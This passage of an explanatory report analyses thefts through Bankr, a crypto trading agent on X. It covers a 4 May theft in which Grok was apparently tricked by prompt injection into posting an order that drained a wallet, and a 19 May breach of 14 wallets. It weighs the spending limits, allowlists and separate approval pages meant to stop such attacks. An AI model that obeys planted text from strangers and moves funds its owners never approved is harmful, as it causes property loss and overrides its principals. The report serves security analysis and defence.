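Deployer announced that 80% of the funds had been returned and that Bankr would discuss the rest with the DRB community. At CryptoSlate's valuation, the remaining 20% was worth $31,000 to $40,000. Some reports described the unreturned money as an informal bug bounty, the payment companies offer to people who report security flaws.

The DRB Task Force, a group of the token's supporters, rejected that description and called the episode outright theft. It told BeInCrypto that the attacker had offered to return the 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details. Rivera Campos also wrote that the attacker returned the money only after the community had identified him.

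The attacker's behaviour fits the Task Force's account better. He sold the tokens immediately, and his X profile disappeared within minutes of the transfer. Someone who wanted to demonstrate a flaw could have moved a few dollars' worth of DRB and told Bankr. In any case, the recovery depended on the attacker being identifiable and willing to negotiate, because neither Bankr nor Base could take the tokens back.

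The OECD's incident monitor had classed the events of 2025 as a hazard. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* classes the theft of 4 May as an incident because the loss of the tokens was a clear harm to property.

### Fourteen wallets on 19 May

On 19 May Bankr received reports of compromised wallets and stopped all swaps, transfers and token launches. It then posted that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets and that it would reimburse "any and all lost funds", according to MetaTrader's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026). When one user asked the Bankr agent about their money, it replied that their balances of BNKR and USDC (a token meant to be worth one dollar) were already zero and that nobody could reverse the transactions, according to BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* (2026).

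Estimates of the loss differ widely, partly because they don't all measure the same thing. AMBCrypto's *Bankr deactivates 14 wallets that were compromised in an attack* gives $150,000 as the total, but Cointelegraph reported that amount as the largest loss from any one wallet. QuillAudits' *The Quill Sentinel May 2026* (2026), a newsletter from a blockchain software auditor, puts the total at $170,000. The highest published figure is about $440,000.

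If Cointelegraph is right about the largest loss, QuillAudits' total leaves only $20,000 for the other 13 wallets. That is possible, since a few people often hold most of the money, but such a small remainder makes the higher figure more plausible. Bankr doesn't appear to have published its own total, a final report on the cause, or confirmation that it has repaid the victims.

SlowMist, a blockchain security company, blamed the trust between Grok and Bankr, and its founder, Yu Xian, named prompt injection as part of the method. This explanation fits the 4 May theft well but the 19 May thefts poorly. An order from Grok's account could spend only from Grok's wallet, and Bankr had restored the block on Grok. To rob 14 other wallets this way, the attacker would have had to trick the accounts linked to each one, or find a flaw that let one account spend another's money.

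The security officer of Halborn, another blockchain security company, suggested instead that keys or login sessions had been stolen, as did Austen Allred, an entrepreneur and one of the victims. A login session keeps a person logged in to a website, and a thief who copies it can act as that person without knowing the password.

Bankr's advice to the victims supports this explanation. It told them to abandon the affected wallets, create new ones on clean devices, cancel any standing permissions to spend, and check for malware and rogue browser extensions. AMBCrypto reported that Bankr gave this advice because the attacker might have the private key or the seed phrase, a list of words from which software can regenerate the key. These steps wouldn't help much if the attacker had only tricked a chatbot into posting. But a company that doesn't yet know the cause might give the same advice as a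 precaution. QuillAudits also lists Bankr among the month's private key failures, though its one-line entry gives no evidence.

An attacker with the credentials that Bankr uses to spend from its users' wallets could have emptied far more than 14 of them, unless Bankr's shutdown came very quickly. It seems more likely that those 14 users had something in common, such as a malicious browser extension or private keys they had exported and stored carelessly.

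### What the limits would have stopped

Bankr now has two sets of controls. The wallet's settings apply to every order, whether it comes from X, the terminal or a program. They include the $500 transaction and daily limits, the allowlist of recipients, a pause button and a way to block unusual calls to contracts. The other set applies to API keys, the passwords that programs use to send orders to Bankr. A key can be read-only, work only from certain internet addresses, or have its own allowlist. Bankr submits a transaction only if it passes both sets.

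According to Bankr's developer guide, the wallet settings are applied when Bankr submits a transaction to the blockchain, so they hold regardless of a language model's earlier output. To apply the dollar limits, Bankr gets a price for the tokens from a trading service, and it refuses the transaction if it can't get one. Otherwise, a thief could take any amount of an obscure token, because Bankr would have no dollar value to compare with the limit. By default, a new address on the allowlist can't receive anything for 24 hours, but owners can set the wait anywhere from zero to a week.

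The table tests these controls against the trick of 4 May and the two likeliest explanations of 19 May.

| Control | Default | Tricked chatbot (4 May) | Stolen login (possibly 19 May) | Stolen private key (possibly 19 May) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch that disables orders from X replies | Optional | Stops the transfer if the owner has used it | No effect on orders given in the terminal | No effect |
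| $500 limits | On | Stop the transfer | Slow the thief, who may be able to raise them | No effect |
| Refusal when there is no price | On whenever a limit is on | Not needed, since DRB had a price | Protects tokens without a price, while a limit is on | No effect |
| Allowlist with a waiting period | Off | Stops the transfer if the owner has turned it on | Delays the thief, who may be able to turn it off | No effect |
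| Pause | Off | Works only if someone has already paused the wallet | Stops the thief until someone lifts it | No effect |

The last column is the same in every row because these controls exist only in Bankr's software, and a thief who has the private key can send transactions directly to Base. Bankr's shutdown on 19 May had the same weakness. It could stop only a thief who was using Bankr, and it also stopped the victims from using Bankr to move what they had left.

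Only the default settings matter for Grok's wallet, because nobody at xAI was managing it. The switch for X replies would have prevented the theft, but someone would have had to log in as Grok to use it. CryptoSlate listed the switch among controls that owners already had, while BeInCrypto reported that Bankr had just introduced it. The switch isn't on Bankr's current list of wallet settings. The controls on API keys, which Deployer also recommended after the theft, wouldn't have helped, since the order came through X.

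The $500 daily limit would have blocked the DRB transfer without anyone having to watch for it. Even at $150,000, the low end of Rivera Campos's estimate, the transfer was 300 times the limit. An attacker who kept to the limit would have needed 300 days to take the same amount, and would have had to keep tricking Grok without anyone noticing. The limit gives much less protection to a person with $400 in their wallet, who could still lose all of it to one bad order.

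Bankr's guide already described these limits on 14 May, before the 19 May thefts, with the same $500 defaults. If they had been active on all 14 wallets, a thief going through Bankr could have taken at most $7,000 in a day, but even AMBCrypto's total is more than 20 times that. Perhaps some owners had raised their limits, or Bankr hadn't yet applied the defaults to older wallets. Otherwise the thief must have changed the limits or avoided them. According to the guide, changing them requires logging in to Bankr's website, and an API key isn't enough. A stolen login or private key would therefore explain the losses better than a stolen API key, and much better than a trick involving Grok.

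The allowlist might hinder even a thief with a stolen login, because a newly added address takes a day to become active. The owner can use that time to notice and pause the wallet. But the guide describes no waiting period for turning the allowlist off. If that takes effect immediately, a thief who finds the setting can avoid the delay.

### Approval outside the conversation

A dollar limit caps the loss from a mistake, but it doesn't confirm that anyone wanted the transaction. In its safety instructions for developers, Bankr warns that transactions a program submits directly execute "with no confirmation prompt". By contrast, the user has to agree twice when buying through Base's *Bankr Plugin*, which lets an AI assistant find and buy tokens that people have launched through Bankr. Bankr provides only the list of tokens, and Base's own tool makes the purchase.

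The assistant first shows the user the token and asks for an explicit instruction to buy a stated amount. Base also tells it to confirm the token's address, because several tokens can share a symbol and their creators can choose misleading names. Once the user agrees, Base's tool produces a link to an approval page, and the swap proceeds only after the user approves it there.

The approval page protects a wallet better than the request for confirmation in the chat. The chat request relies on a language model following an instruction, and the model might misread the answer or follow a stranger's text instead. A stranger might get Grok to post "yes" in a thread, but a chatbot that only posts replies can't open a separate page and approve a payment, and nobody at xAI would have had a reason to approve it.

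CryptoSlate recommends a similar separation, in which an assistant drafts the transaction and a different wallet program approves it. This wouldn't stop someone who has the private key. It might not stop someone with a stolen login either, if the same login opens the approval page. It would also take away much of Bankr's appeal on X, where a user can order a trade and see it completed without leaving the thread. One compromise would be to require approval only for large payments or new recipients. The transfer of 4 May would have needed approval because of its size, and very probably also because the recipient was new.

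### Who bears the loss

American banks faced the same problem in the autumn of 2026 and were more restrictive. In October, Citi said it didn't let outside AI agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions, though customers could still give certain services read-only access (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Bank of America wanted a human to approve any money leaving an account, and was still working out who should be liable when an AI authorises a payment.

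*Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Citi updated its online user agreement in November to warn against using outside agents on its website and app. The new terms treat whatever an agent does as the customer's own act if the customer gave it access. The customer is responsible even for losses after someone hacks the agent, according to *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) on the South Korean news site Wikitree.

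Citi's rule resembles Bankr's position that whoever controls an X account controls its wallet. It also extends an older principle in Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers* (2024), under which the bank treats a request made with the customer's login details as authorised, whoever is using the website. But the agreement lets Citibank reject a transfer, and the bank can ask the receiving bank to return the money after a transfer is completed. For some domestic transfers, if Citibank needs more than ten business days to investigate an error the customer reports, it normally gives the customer a provisional refund within that time. Bankr can also refuse a payment, but once the blockchain has recorded it, there is no receiving bank to ask for the money back.

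Under terms like Citi's, the victims of 19 May might have had to bear their own losses because they had chosen to use an agent. Bankr's promise to repay everyone was more generous, but it came after the theft, and users can't assume Bankr would do the same after a larger one, or that it could afford to.

Citi's rule depends on a customer having given an agent access, and there is no sign that xAI ever gave Bankr access, so the rule doesn't settle the case of Grok's wallet. According to Bankr, the wallet belonged to whoever controlled Grok's X account, which would make the missing 20% xAI's loss. But DRB's supporters tracked down the attacker, and Deployer proposed deciding with them what to do with the remaining money.
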